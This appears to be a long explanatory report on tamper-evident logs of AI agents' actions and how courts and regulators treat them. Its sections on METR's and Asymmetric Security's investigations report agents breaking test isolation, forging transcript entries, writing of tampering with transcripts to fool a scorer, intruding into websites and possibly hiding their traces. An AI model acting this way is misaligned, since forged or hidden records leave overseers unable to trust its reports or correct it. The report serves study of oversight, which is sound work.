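| Share lost by accident | Missing records of compliant emails | Missing records of violations | Chance that a missing record hides a violation |
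|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,980 | 510 | 20% |
| 0.1% | 99 | About 500 | 83% |

A missing record is suspicious in both cases, because only 1% of all emails break the policy. But with the less reliable system, four out of five gaps are still innocent. If an auditor looks only at probabilities, a careless firm can explain away a gap more easily than a careful one, which gives firms an incentive to be careless. The client therefore needs the firm to accept a duty to keep the log and a consequence for losing it, whatever the reason.

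The parties' contract could say that the firm compensates the client for a leaked file if the record of its approval is missing, unless the firm can produce that approval from another source. The auditor would still report "undecidable", and nobody would have to claim that Alvarez failed to approve the email. This rule would be fairest for records that the firm controlled and had agreed to keep. It would be harsh if an outside provider had lost the records, or if the firm had deleted them on a schedule that the client had accepted.

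### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI gave outside researchers unusually good access to records after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, when the agents were taking a cybersecurity test and were supposed to be isolated from one another, and relied on two main records.

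| | Transcripts | Message board |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | The actions and written reasoning of about 1,300 agents | More than 70,000 messages and files |
| Who wrote it | OpenAI's software, from each agent's output and tool calls | The agents |
| Who supplied it | OpenAI, which chose the transcripts with keyword searches | OpenAI, which copied an internal server on 20 July |
| Known gaps | Most lack a little activity, and some contain false entries | Agents also communicated elsewhere |

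The researchers couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but OpenAI gave them more data when they asked. The first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the break-in. OpenAI later provided 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, from a search for agents that had used the message board. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and METR noticed no sign that it had.

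METR tested whether the transcripts were complete by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking in the transcripts for the actions that had written them. The researchers concluded that the transcripts covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board that week. This test can't reveal an action missing from both the board and the transcripts, and OpenAI had supplied both records. One date has outside support, because the transcripts are consistent with Hugging Face's statement that it cut off the attackers on 13 July.

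The agents also made false log entries, which Zhao's model assumes an audited party never does. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, list commands that the agents didn't run, because the agents had found a way to run one command while the transcript showed another. All the false entries that METR found were small and obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones.

Applying Zhao's verdicts to some possible claims about that week gives a mixed result.

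| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agents stayed isolated from one another | Contradicted | Each message that one agent left for another broke the isolation |
| Every command in the transcripts really ran | Contradicted | METR found false entries |
| No agent edited a transcript after the software had saved it | Undecidable | METR saw no successful attempt but couldn't rule one out |
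| No agent deleted or changed messages on the board | Undecidable | Agents had gained enough access to do so by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied it |

METR thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board, because the attempts it saw had failed and the agents had little reason to make more. This judgment is more useful than "undecidable" alone, as long as readers can examine METR's reasons.

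The transcripts also gave METR evidence of the agents' purpose, which a list of actions rarely provides. At least 20% of the agents wrote that they were interested in tampering with their transcripts. In the cases METR saw, the aim was to fool the test's automated scorer, not people. METR therefore had more evidence of the agents' aims than the logs in Zhao's case gave of Alvarez's. But the models under investigation wrote this reasoning, and it may not fully explain what they did.

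The researchers also had far too much text to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The model made errors and often accepted the agents' point of view without question. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called its analysis "very credulous". METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled it.

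Better records would not have answered every question, because OpenAI also defined the investigation's scope. The agreed questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended or how OpenAI had investigated it. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the published report. METR said that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also acknowledged that, in some editing and redaction decisions, it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators.

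OpenAI's own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers the longer period and states that the company engaged advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. California has since sued OpenAI over this and other incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so a court may have to decide who was responsible. OpenAI has agreed to give METR and three other evaluators deeper access to its models and monitoring systems.

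### Asymmetric Security's investigation

*Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) describes what Asymmetric Security learned in 48 hours, without any of OpenAI's internal records, about OpenAI agents that had targeted Australian government websites and other organisations between March and September. The firm used public data, including reports from a website-scanning service, copies of requests in a web archive and saved messages from a wiki.

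These services had no stake in the dispute, so they come closer to Zhao's independent writers than anything OpenAI could supply. But none of them set out to audit agents, and each recorded only the activity that passed through it. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that no outside expert had confirmed the findings at the time, and that Asymmetric had given little detail about how it reached them.

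Majid and colleagues could establish from the public records that someone had reached unreleased test versions of several websites and retrieved some data, all of it public as far as they knew. They also found attempts to open files that might expose private information, but no evidence that any succeeded. They could not rule out access to sensitive data, because some records were missing or closed to them. The agents had used private accounts on the scanning service and a notification service whose messages expire after 12 hours by default, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI’s runaway agents covered their tracks while targeting govt websites* (2026). The Straits Times reported that one temporary email inbox was set to delete itself after 48 hours.

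Asymmetric couldn't establish whether the agents had meant to hide their activity, and Zhao's argument about identical records explains why. An agent might choose the notification service because its messages disappear, or because its own tools can't download the data directly, in which case the messages disappear only because that is the default. An investigator who arrives weeks later finds the same gap in the record either way. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites* reports that the firm left open whether this was deliberate concealment or a side effect of limits that the test placed on the agents.

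OpenAI's records might help separate them. A co-founder of Asymmetric said in Antena 3's *Au acționat ca niște hackeri umani* that the company has the main access to the agents' reasoning logs, and that the affected organisations hold some records of their own. If an agent had written that it wanted messages nobody could read later, this would be strong evidence of concealment, much like the reasoning METR found in its transcripts. The websites' logs might show which files the agents opened. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, one of the affected organisations, has said that nobody accessed private information on its site, but three others did not respond to requests for comment.

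If OpenAI had the relevant reasoning logs and refused to let an independent investigator see them, it would be reasonable to infer that the logs were unfavorable to OpenAI. That inference would be much weaker for messages that expired on another company's server before anyone knew they mattered.

Speed therefore matters, but companies rarely disclose such incidents quickly. Manifold Security, which sells AI security products, examined 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, and only 12% of the disclosures gave the exact model and version. After 70 days, an outside investigator could not recover a message that expired after 12 hours, and in most cases wouldn't know which model's records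 to request.

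## How do courts and regulators treat these logs?

If the client sues over the leaked file, the court must decide whether it may consider the agent's log at all (admissibility), and then how far to believe it (weight). Courts admit many records that they end up giving little weight. A regulator may simply ask whether the firm kept the log that the law required.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

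The AI Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include systems for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, and AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as lifts. An agent that summarises and emails a law firm's files probably falls into neither group, so the Act may not require the firm to keep a log.

For high-risk systems, the Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

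| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

The European Commission's *Article 12* page lists three purposes for the log: spotting risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after release, and helping deployers check how it is working. The article specifies the log's contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a street against a watch list. That log must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Since all three purposes concern a system in use, Article 12 doesn't clearly require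 a log of the training run.

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26* page, companies must keep logs for as long as the system's purpose requires, and for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. Six months is longer than the 70-day median delay in disclosing agent incidents, but a lawsuit may begin years after the event.

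None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The amendment also lets the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, order companies under its direct supervision to retain data. The office's inspectors may copy records. They can then detect later changes to a log by comparing it with their copy, even if the company never used a hash chain.

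### Does the Act require tamper evidence?

Article 12 doesn't require tamper-evident logs, although vendors often claim it does. It contains nothing about hashes, signatures or protection against editing, and the retention rules in Articles 19 and 26 don't add such requirements. Zhao points out that Article 12 also doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim.

Some researchers read more into Article 12 of the EU AI Act. Racioppi (2026) argues in *Mandato*, a paper on an unfinished system for authorising and recording agents' actions, that the decisive question under Article 12 is whether a log can be shown to be complete and unaltered. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls aren't enough where people and AI share high-risk work, because many failures come from how people delegate and supervise that work.

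These are arguments about how to interpret the law. Racioppi's has some force, because Article 12 requires "a level of traceability" that suits the system's purpose, and a log that staff can rewrite unnoticed may not provide it. A company that has altered its log has arguably not "kept" it either. But a regulator who accepted both points could still be satisfied with strict access controls and a copy on separate storage. A buyer should therefore treat tamper evidence as a good way to make a log credible, not as a requirement of the Act.

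Technical standards may eventually give more detail. Companies don't have to follow them, but a company that follows a standard the EU has formally adopted for the Act benefits from a presumption that it meets the requirements the standard covers. Neither of the two relevant standards is finished:

- prEN 18229-1 covers logging under the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the May draft from Europe's standards bodies, went out for comment with a warning that it is not yet a European Standard. Its clause on log protection shares a page with storage, retention and the start of the next topic, so it can't contain much detail on tamper evidence.
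- ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1 depends on it. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) entered its comment stage in November 2025, with a listed publication date of 14 June 2027.

If that date holds, providers of Annex III systems will have less than six months to apply the finished standard. The EU cited the delay in preparing standards as one reason for postponing the duties.

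### What EU law presumes about timestamps and ledgers

Separate EU rules make some tamper-evident records easier to use in court. The eIDAS Regulation of 2014 covers electronic signatures, timestamps and similar services, and a 2024 amendment added electronic ledgers. A "qualified" service comes from a provider that a national authority has approved and supervises. EU courts must presume certain facts about the output of a qualified service, so a party that disputes those facts has to produce evidence against them.

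| | Qualified timestamp (Article 41) | Qualified electronic ledger (Article 45k) |
|---|---|---|
| What the court presumes | The date and time are accurate, and the stamped data have not changed | The records are in their correct and unique time order and have not changed |
| What the other side can try to prove | The clock was wrong, or someone stole the provider's key | The ledger put records in the wrong order, or someone altered them |
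| What the court does not presume | The data are true or complete | The records are true, or cover every event |

Suppose the law firm obtained a qualified timestamp for its signed head, "four entries, 61d8", on 7 March. The court would presume that this head existed then and has not changed. The presumption covers only the head, because the firm did not submit the four entries themselves. To extend it to the entries, an expert would have to show that they still produce 61d8. The client could accept all of this and still argue that the firm left out the email or timestamped a second version of the log on the same day.

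The firm's own hash chain would not count as a qualified ledger, because one or more qualified providers must create and manage one. A public blockchain run by anonymous computers would fail for the same reason. A court can't reject either record merely because it is electronic or unqualified, but the firm would have to prove that the record was reliable.

Racioppi plans to put qualified timestamps on the Merkle roots of an agent's log, and correctly expects the timestamps to benefit from the presumption of integrity. He acknowledges that an operator could still suppress entries before the next timestamp. The presumption wouldn't help a client who suspected the operator of doing so.

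### Getting a log into a US court

Now suppose the client sues in a US federal court, and the firm offers its log as evidence that the agent never sent the email. The firm must first authenticate the log, which means showing that it is what the firm claims it is. It doesn't necessarily need a live witness, because since December 2017 the Federal Rules of Evidence have allowed written certificates in two situations:

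- Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generated. A qualified person certifies that the system produces accurate results.
- Rule 902(14) covers copies of data. A qualified person certifies that a process of digital identification, usually a comparison of hashes, shows that the copy matches the original.

The firm must give the client written notice and a chance to inspect the records and the certificate. The client should check what a Rule 902(14) certificate covers, because matching hashes show only that the copy is identical to the log that was copied. If an employee deleted the entry in March and a technician copied the log in June, the hashes would still match.

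The firm also faces the rule against hearsay, which generally excludes out-of-court statements offered to prove what they assert. An employee's note that "the client approved this" is such a statement. The business-records exception may let it in if someone with knowledge made the note at about the time of the event, as a regular practice of the business. The court can still exclude the note if the client shows that its source or the way the firm prepared it was untrustworthy.

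Entries that software writes automatically may not be hearsay. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that map coordinates generated by Google Earth were not hearsay, because no person had made the statement. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules, takes a similar view of AI output in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). He notes that the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and that nobody can cross-examine an AI process. An agent's log may therefore need a separate analysis for each kind of entry.

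The firm relies on the absence of an entry. Rule 803(7) lets a party use a gap in a regularly kept business record as evidence that something didn't happen, unless the other side shows that the circumstances indicate a lack of trustworthiness. The client could point out that the firm's staff could edit the log, and that the mail server lists a delivery missing from it. If the client instead offered the log against the firm, it would not need the business-records exception, because a party's own statements are not hearsay when its opponent offers them.

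### Admissibility and weight

To authenticate a log, the firm needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is genuine. For most other conditions of admissibility, such as those of the business-records exception, the judge must find it more likely than not that the condition is met. Furman's committee has proposed writing the more-likely-than-not standard into the rules, because some courts have confused it with the lower standard for authentication.

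A log that passes these tests can still be weak evidence. The table shows how the same fact can affect the two decisions differently.

| Evidence about the log | Effect on admissibility | Effect on weight |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's technician certifies that the logging software works | Usually enough to authenticate the log | Small, since the technician works for the firm |
| The original and the copy have the same hash | Authenticates the copy | None on whether somebody edited the original earlier |
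| A university holds the signed head from 7 March, and it matches | Helpful but not required | Strong evidence that nobody has changed the entries since |
| The outside mail server lists a delivery that the log lacks | May support an objection that the log is untrustworthy | Strong evidence that the log is incomplete |

Tamper evidence therefore matters more for a log's weight than for its admissibility. A court may well admit an ordinary editable log, but the opposing party can then challenge its reliability before the jury.

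### Where proposed Rule 707 stands

Lawyers also disagree about evidence in which an AI system draws a conclusion. If an expert witness relies on an AI tool, Rule 702 requires the expert's side to show that the methods were reliable. A party that offers the output without an expert may avoid this test. According to the National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026), such output usually only has to be relevant and authenticated. In an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), law professor Jeffrey Bellin says that no evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

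Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the reliability test for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence. The committee opened it for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, objected that the rule might cover location data and surveillance footage that courts already admit routinely, according to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Others worried that only wealthy parties could afford the experts.

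In May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend the rule for now and redrafted it. The new version would cover only "artificial intelligence", require notice to the other side, and ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof of reliability. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that it would be more than three years before any version could take effect.

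The committee heard from expert panels on 15 October. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the panellists struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary software use. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI rules project.

Rule 707 would probably not affect most entries in an agent's log. An entry such as "Email accepted by the mail server at 14:07:03" records an event that a human witness could report without being an expert. The rule would matter much more for an AI system's analysis of a log. If a party called no expert and offered an analysis like the one GPT-5.6 Sol produced for METR, the redrafted rule would require proof that the model had read the transcripts reliably.

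### The Post Office Horizon cases

The Horizon scandal in the UK shows the harm courts can do by presuming that computer records are reliable. From 1999 the Post Office used Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmasters who ran the branches and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, and some went to prison.

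Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't. A subpostmaster who blamed Horizon therefore had to find evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the technical records.

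In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament passed a law in 2024 to quash most of the remaining ones.

A tamper-evident log would have helped with only part of this. If each branch had received a signed head every evening, a subpostmaster could have shown that someone had altered an old transaction. But if a bug had caused a false shortfall, the log would have preserved it like any other entry. An independent record of the same payments, such as a bank's, could have helped expose the error. Subpostmasters also needed Fujitsu's list of known faults, which no transaction log would contain.

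Under eIDAS, a qualified timestamp comes from a supervised provider with no stake in the dispute, and the presumption covers only the time and integrity of the data. By contrast, the presumption that English courts applied to Horizon helped the Post Office use a system that it and its supplier controlled to prove that money was missing.

From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice held a call for evidence on reforming the presumption, which was still in force when the call closed. Under the presumption, the law firm's client might have to produce evidence that the agent's software was faulty before the firm had to prove that it worked.

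### OpenAI's deleted book datasets

In a group of lawsuits in New York, writers accuse OpenAI of training its models on their books without permission. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed two book collections, Books1 and Books2, which together held 67 billion tokens. The writers say the books came from Library Genesis, a pirate library. OpenAI deleted both datasets in 2022, before the writers sued.

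The parties then argued about why OpenAI had deleted the datasets. OpenAI first said that it no longer used them, but later claimed that its reasons were protected by lawyer-client privilege. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang found that OpenAI had waived the privilege by changing its position, and ordered it to hand over internal messages about the deletion. OpenAI said it would challenge the order. The reason for the deletion matters because US courts can award up to $150,000 per book for wilful infringement, compared with the usual maximum of $30,000.

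If OpenAI had published the Merkle root of each dataset in 2020 and kept the hashes of the individual books, an author could have checked for a book even after OpenAI had deleted the text. The author would have obtained the same file from the pirate library, processed it in the same way and looked for a matching hash. Without the individual hashes, the root would have been of little use, because nobody could have produced an inclusion proof from it. As with the novelist's book, finding no match would not have proved that OpenAI hadn't used the book.

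A version history could also have recorded who authorised the deletion, when, and for what stated reason, which would have made it harder for OpenAI to change its account later. But an entry that read "no longer in use" would have proved only that someone gave that reason at the time. The authors would still have needed the internal messages to find out whether it was the real reason.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

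Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. Getty claimed that Stability had copied millions of its photographs for training. UK copyright law covers copying that takes place in the UK, so this claim depended on where the training had happened. Stability said it had trained the model on servers abroad.

In December 2023, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith refused to dismiss the training claim in *Getty Images v Stability AI* before trial, because further evidence might still have shown that some of the training took place in the UK. Getty never found enough evidence and dropped the claim during the trial in June 2025. In November 2025, the judge rejected Getty's argument that the model itself was an infringing copy, because its weights did not store the photographs. Getty won a narrow trademark claim over early versions of the model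 that reproduced its watermarks, and later received permission to appeal on whether the model was an infringing copy.

A committed training log might have shortened the argument over location, but only if it recorded where the computers were, because hashes of data, code and checkpoints are the same wherever training takes place. Stability could have logged the identity of each server, signed with a key built into its hardware, and the cloud provider could have confirmed which building housed it. Even that record would not have shown whether employees in London copied photographs while preparing the data or running small experiments outside the logged run.

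The log would not have affected the claim that went to judgment. Both sides accepted that Stability had used at least some of Getty's photographs, and the court had to decide the legal question of whether a set of weights counts as a copy of those photographs.

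## How can entries be deleted or corrected without breaking the log?

A court may want the law firm to keep a log that also contains data the firm has to delete. Suppose the agent emailed a client a summary that describes the medical history of Ines Duarte, a witness. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people can often require an organisation to erase their personal data, and the organisation normally has a month to respond. A client's contract may also require the firm to destroy the client's papers when a case ends. Other entries are wrong, for instance because a faulty address book supplied the wrong name.

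An append-only log doesn't allow entries to be deleted or corrected. Removing the entry about Duarte would break the hash chain, and an auditor couldn't tell the removal from tampering. If the firm keeps the personal data outside the chain from the start, it can later delete the data without changing any hash.

### A log that allows erasure

The firm divides each record into a payload and a chain entry. The payload holds the details, such as the recipient and text of an email, and the firm encrypts it with a random key that it uses for nothing else. The chain entry holds a few basic facts and a commitment to the payload:

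```
commitment_i = H(salt_i || payload_i)
h_i          = H(h_(i-1) || date_i || type_i || commitment_i)
```

Each salt is a secret, random 256-bit number. To prove what the agent sent, the firm gives an auditor the payload and its salt. The auditor hashes them together and compares the result with the commitment in the chain. This table shows the log after the firm handled Duarte's request, with each commitment represented by four characters.

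| Entry | In the chain | Outside the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 April, file read, 5b1e | Encrypted payload, key and salt |
| 2 | 2 April, email sent, c07a | Nothing |
| 3 | 3 April, email sent, 88d3 | Encrypted payload, key and salt |
| 4 | 20 May, payload of entry 2 deleted, 1f96 | Encrypted details of the request, key and salt |

The firm erased the data in four steps:

1. It searched the payloads and found that entry 2 concerned Duarte.
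2. It destroyed the key and salt for entry 2 and deleted the encrypted payload.
3. It told the other organisations that had received the data, such as the model provider, about the erasure. The GDPR usually requires this.
4. It added entry 4, which records the deletion.

The commitment c07a is still in the chain, so every link verifies, as do the signed heads that outsiders already hold. An auditor who asks for the payload of entry 2 finds nothing, but entry 4 records the reason.

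The firm destroys the key because copies of the encrypted payload may survive in old backups, where they are hard to find and delete. Without the key, nobody can read them. This works only if the backups don't contain the key. If the firm keeps backups of its key store for 30 days, the erasure isn't complete until those 30 days have passed.

At 32 bytes each, the keys and salts add only 6.4 MB to a log of 100,000 entries. A harder problem is that one payload may concern several people. Destroying the key to entry 2 also erases what the email said about everyone else. The firm could instead encrypt and commit to each field separately, so it can erase the paragraph about Duarte and keep the recipient's address.

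Erasure also destroys evidence. The client may still have the email, but without the salt nobody can show that it matches c07a. The client could have asked for the salt when the email arrived, but then the firm could no longer destroy every copy on its own.

### Why the salt has to be secret

As with the short form in a training log, outsiders could recover Duarte's email address from its plain hash by hashing likely addresses until one matches. Her employer's staff directory might be enough. Even without it, they could try a billion leaked addresses in about a second, since a good graphics card computes billions of SHA-256 hashes per second.

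With a salt, anyone trying to recover the address from its hash would have to guess both the address and the salt, a 256-bit random number, which isn't feasible. The firm has to keep its salts secret, because anyone who has the salt can test guesses as easily as if there were none. Websites that store hashed passwords usually keep each salt next to its hash, because they only want to slow attackers down.

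Each entry also needs its own salt. If the firm used one salt throughout, the same address would always give the same commitment, and an outsider could see which entries concerned the same person. Destroying the salt for Duarte would also leave the firm unable to prove any other entry.

### Deleting the right key

Kodathala's aiAuthZ, a gateway for agents' tool calls, can delete logged content without breaking the hash chain. When entries pass their retention period, the software clears their encrypted payloads, marks the entries as redacted and adds a record of the redaction to the chain. The chain still verifies because its hashes cover short digests of the content instead of the encrypted data.

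Kodathala's gateway differs from the law firm's design in two ways. It encrypts everything with one master key, so it deletes the encrypted payload and keeps the key, although Kodathala calls this crypto-erasure. An old backup of the database would therefore remain readable. Kodathala also does not describe salting the digests. Without a salt, someone could confirm a guess at a short message, such as "approve the transfer", even after the gateway had erased it.

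A separate key for each entry doesn't help if the software can calculate that key again. The program that Bindschaedler and colleagues tested derives its keys in two stages from one master secret:

```
batch key = HKDF(master secret, batch number)
event key = HKDF(batch key, event number)
```

HKDF, a standard function for deriving keys, gives each event its own key, so the operator can give an auditor the keys to three events without exposing the rest. But HKDF always gives the same output for the same inputs, so an operator that deletes an event key can recompute it. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that real erasure requires destroying or replacing the key material for the batch.

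Deleting a batch key doesn't erase the events while the master secret exists, because the key can be derived from it again. To erase one event in a batch of 100, the operator would have to re-encrypt the other 99 with new keys and make sure nobody could derive the old batch key. Independent random keys avoid this, but the operator then has to store and protect every key.

### Tombstones

A tombstone is a marker that replaces a deleted entry. In Sharif's draft logging format, it keeps the entry's identifier, time and link to the previous entry, and adds the date and reason for the deletion. Suppose the deleted entry had the hash 9c07. The next entry still contains 9c07, but the tombstone hashes to d41c because its content is different. The tombstone therefore also stores 9c07, and the auditor's software accepts the broken link because the two copies of 9c07 match.

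No hash in the chain covers the tombstone, so somebody could later change the reason from "staff decision" to "erasure request" without breaking any link. An employee could also replace an embarrassing entry with a tombstone by copying the entry's hash from the next one. The firm can fix this by recording each deletion in a new entry at the end of the log, where later hashes and signed heads protect it.

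The draft also contradicts itself. Under its verification procedure, auditors must flag every mismatched link as tampering, with no exception for tombstones. The tombstone also keeps the original entry's signature, which can't match the new content.

Sharif recommends that a tombstone keep the erased content's fingerprint, if the entry had one, to prove that the content once existed. The fingerprint is an unsalted SHA-256 hash, which the draft describes as impossible to reverse. This is true of a long, unpredictable document, but if the agent sends appointment reminders that differ only in the name and date, an outsider could recover the text by hashing every combination until one matches.

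### Dropping old entries

A firm that deletes all records after a fixed period can drop old entries in a block. In a hash chain, it keeps the signed head from the end of the block, and auditors start verifying from there. In the earlier Merkle tree of eight entries, the firm could delete the first four and keep only N1234, the hash that stands for all of them. It could still prove that the log contains entry 5 by sending L6, N78 and N1234. After dropping a million entries, it would need to keep at most 20 hashes in their place.

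The method leaves no trace of individual entries, so guessable hashes aren't a concern. But it can't remove one person's data from the middle of a log, and it deletes harmless and important entries alike. The flags that Crosby and Wallach add to a Merkle tree could help protect the important ones. If the software flagged entries that the firm had to keep, auditors could check that no deleted branch contained one. Anyone who saved an old entry and its inclusion proof could still prove that the log had contained it.

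### Redactable chains and the trapdoor

Some designs let an authorised party rewrite an entry without changing its hash. *Redactable Blockchains* (Calandra, Bernardo and colleagues, 2025) surveys these methods, most of which use a chameleon hash. This function takes a message and a random number as inputs. Finding two sets of inputs with the same output is easy for anyone who holds a secret called the trapdoor, and infeasible for everyone else.

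A toy version with tiny numbers shows how this works:

```
CH(m, r)  = 2^m × 8^r mod 23
CH(5, 4)  = 18
CH(9, 10) = 18
```

Here "mod 23" means the remainder after dividing by 23. The trapdoor is 3, because 8 is 2 to the power of 3. Somebody who knows this can rewrite the formula as 2 to the power of m + 3r. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps mod 23, so the output depends only on m + 3r mod 11. That sum is 17 for the first pair and 39 for the second, and both leave a remainder of 6 when divided by 11. To replace message 5 with message 9, the holder of the trapdoor solves for an r that gives the same remainder. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows a feasible way to find the trapdoor from the public values.

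Suppose the law firm built its log this way and held the trapdoor. It could change "emailed the file to the newspaper" to "emailed the file to the client", compute a new r, and leave every later hash as it was. The signed heads and the witnesses' countersignatures would still verify. Well-designed schemes also make the new r look as random as the old one, so nobody can tell from the entry whether it has been changed. Calandra and colleagues say these chains can stay tamper-evident, but that holds only against people who don't have the trapdoor. Auditors have to trust whoever does, and the log was meant to make that trust unnecessary.

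Calandra and colleagues describe three ways to assign the trapdoor:

| Who holds the trapdoor | Protection against misuse | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| One authority, such as a company or regulator | Law and internal rules | The authority can rewrite any entry alone |
| A consortium whose members each hold a share | No member can rewrite an entry alone | Members may collude, and nobody may be able to tell who did |
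| Everyone, with a vote on each change | The network rejects changes without enough votes | Safety depends on honest voters |

Old copies are another weakness. An outsider who saved the original entry and its r can show that two versions exist, which helps expose misuse but also means the erasure failed. In simple schemes, the outsider can also work out the trapdoor. In the toy version, 5 + 3 × 4 and 9 + 3 × 10 leave the same remainder, and 3 is the only trapdoor that makes this true. One redaction would therefore let anyone who saw both versions rewrite the whole log. Newer schemes prevent this, but Calandra and colleagues report that many designs are still prototypes.

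An agent's log rarely needs a trapdoor. Destroying an encryption key only lets a firm remove an entry's content, but a trapdoor also lets it substitute false content.

### Correcting an entry

To correct a mistake, the firm adds a new entry that identifies the old one. The new entry needs two times, one for when the fact was true and one for when the firm recorded it. Suppose the log names the wrong person as the approver of an email:

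| Entry | True from | Recorded | Approved by | Replaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 6 March, 11:20 | 6 March, 11:20 | R. Osei | None |
| 31 | 6 March, 11:20 | 20 March, 16:30 | J. Marsh | Entry 14 |

The log now shows that Marsh approved the email, but an auditor can still see that on 10 March it listed Osei as the approver. That history would matter if the firm had disciplined Osei that day, because it would show that the firm relied on a faulty record. If the new entry had only one time, a reader might think that Marsh approved the email on 20 March, after it had been sent.

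*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft format for recording work that people and agents share, handles human edits similarly. The software records each edit to an agent's draft as a new event with the exact changes, the reason and a hash, so a reader can see both what the agent wrote and what the person changed.

A list of exact changes can, however, reveal what a correction was meant to remove. If the firm replaces "Ines Duarte" with "Witness A" and logs that change in plain text, her name is back in the log. The details of a correction therefore belong in an encrypted payload too. Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol doesn't fully keep log contents confidential, and advise against putting sensitive data directly in entries that nobody can delete.

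The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used to require brokers to keep electronic records in a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. In October 2022 it amended Rule 17a-4 to also allow systems that keep a complete, time-stamped audit trail. The trail must include every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it, and must let the broker recreate the original record.

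The SEC rule is a good precedent for corrections but not for erasure. A broker must be able to recover the original record for the whole retention period, often three or six years, so destroying the record's encryption key during that time would break the rule. The rule also doesn't require hashes, so a broker can comply with an audit trail protected only by the broker's own controls.

### Is the leftover hash personal data?

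The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, has issued the main guidance on whether destroying a key satisfies the GDPR. Its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), adopted in final form on 7 July, generally advise against storing personal data on a blockchain. If an organisation needs to do so, it should preferably store only a proof that the data exist, such as a keyed hash or a commitment, and keep the data elsewhere. The table summarises the board's view of each method.

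| What stays on the chain | The EDPB's view |
|---|---|
| Encrypted data | Still personal data. Deleting the key makes them unreadable only until somebody breaks the encryption, and doesn't help if the key has already leaked |
| Unsalted hash | Generally not enough protection on a public blockchain |
| Salted or keyed hash | Personal data, but nobody should be able to link it to the original once the salt or key is gone |
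| Perfectly hiding commitment | Useless once the original data and the random value are gone |

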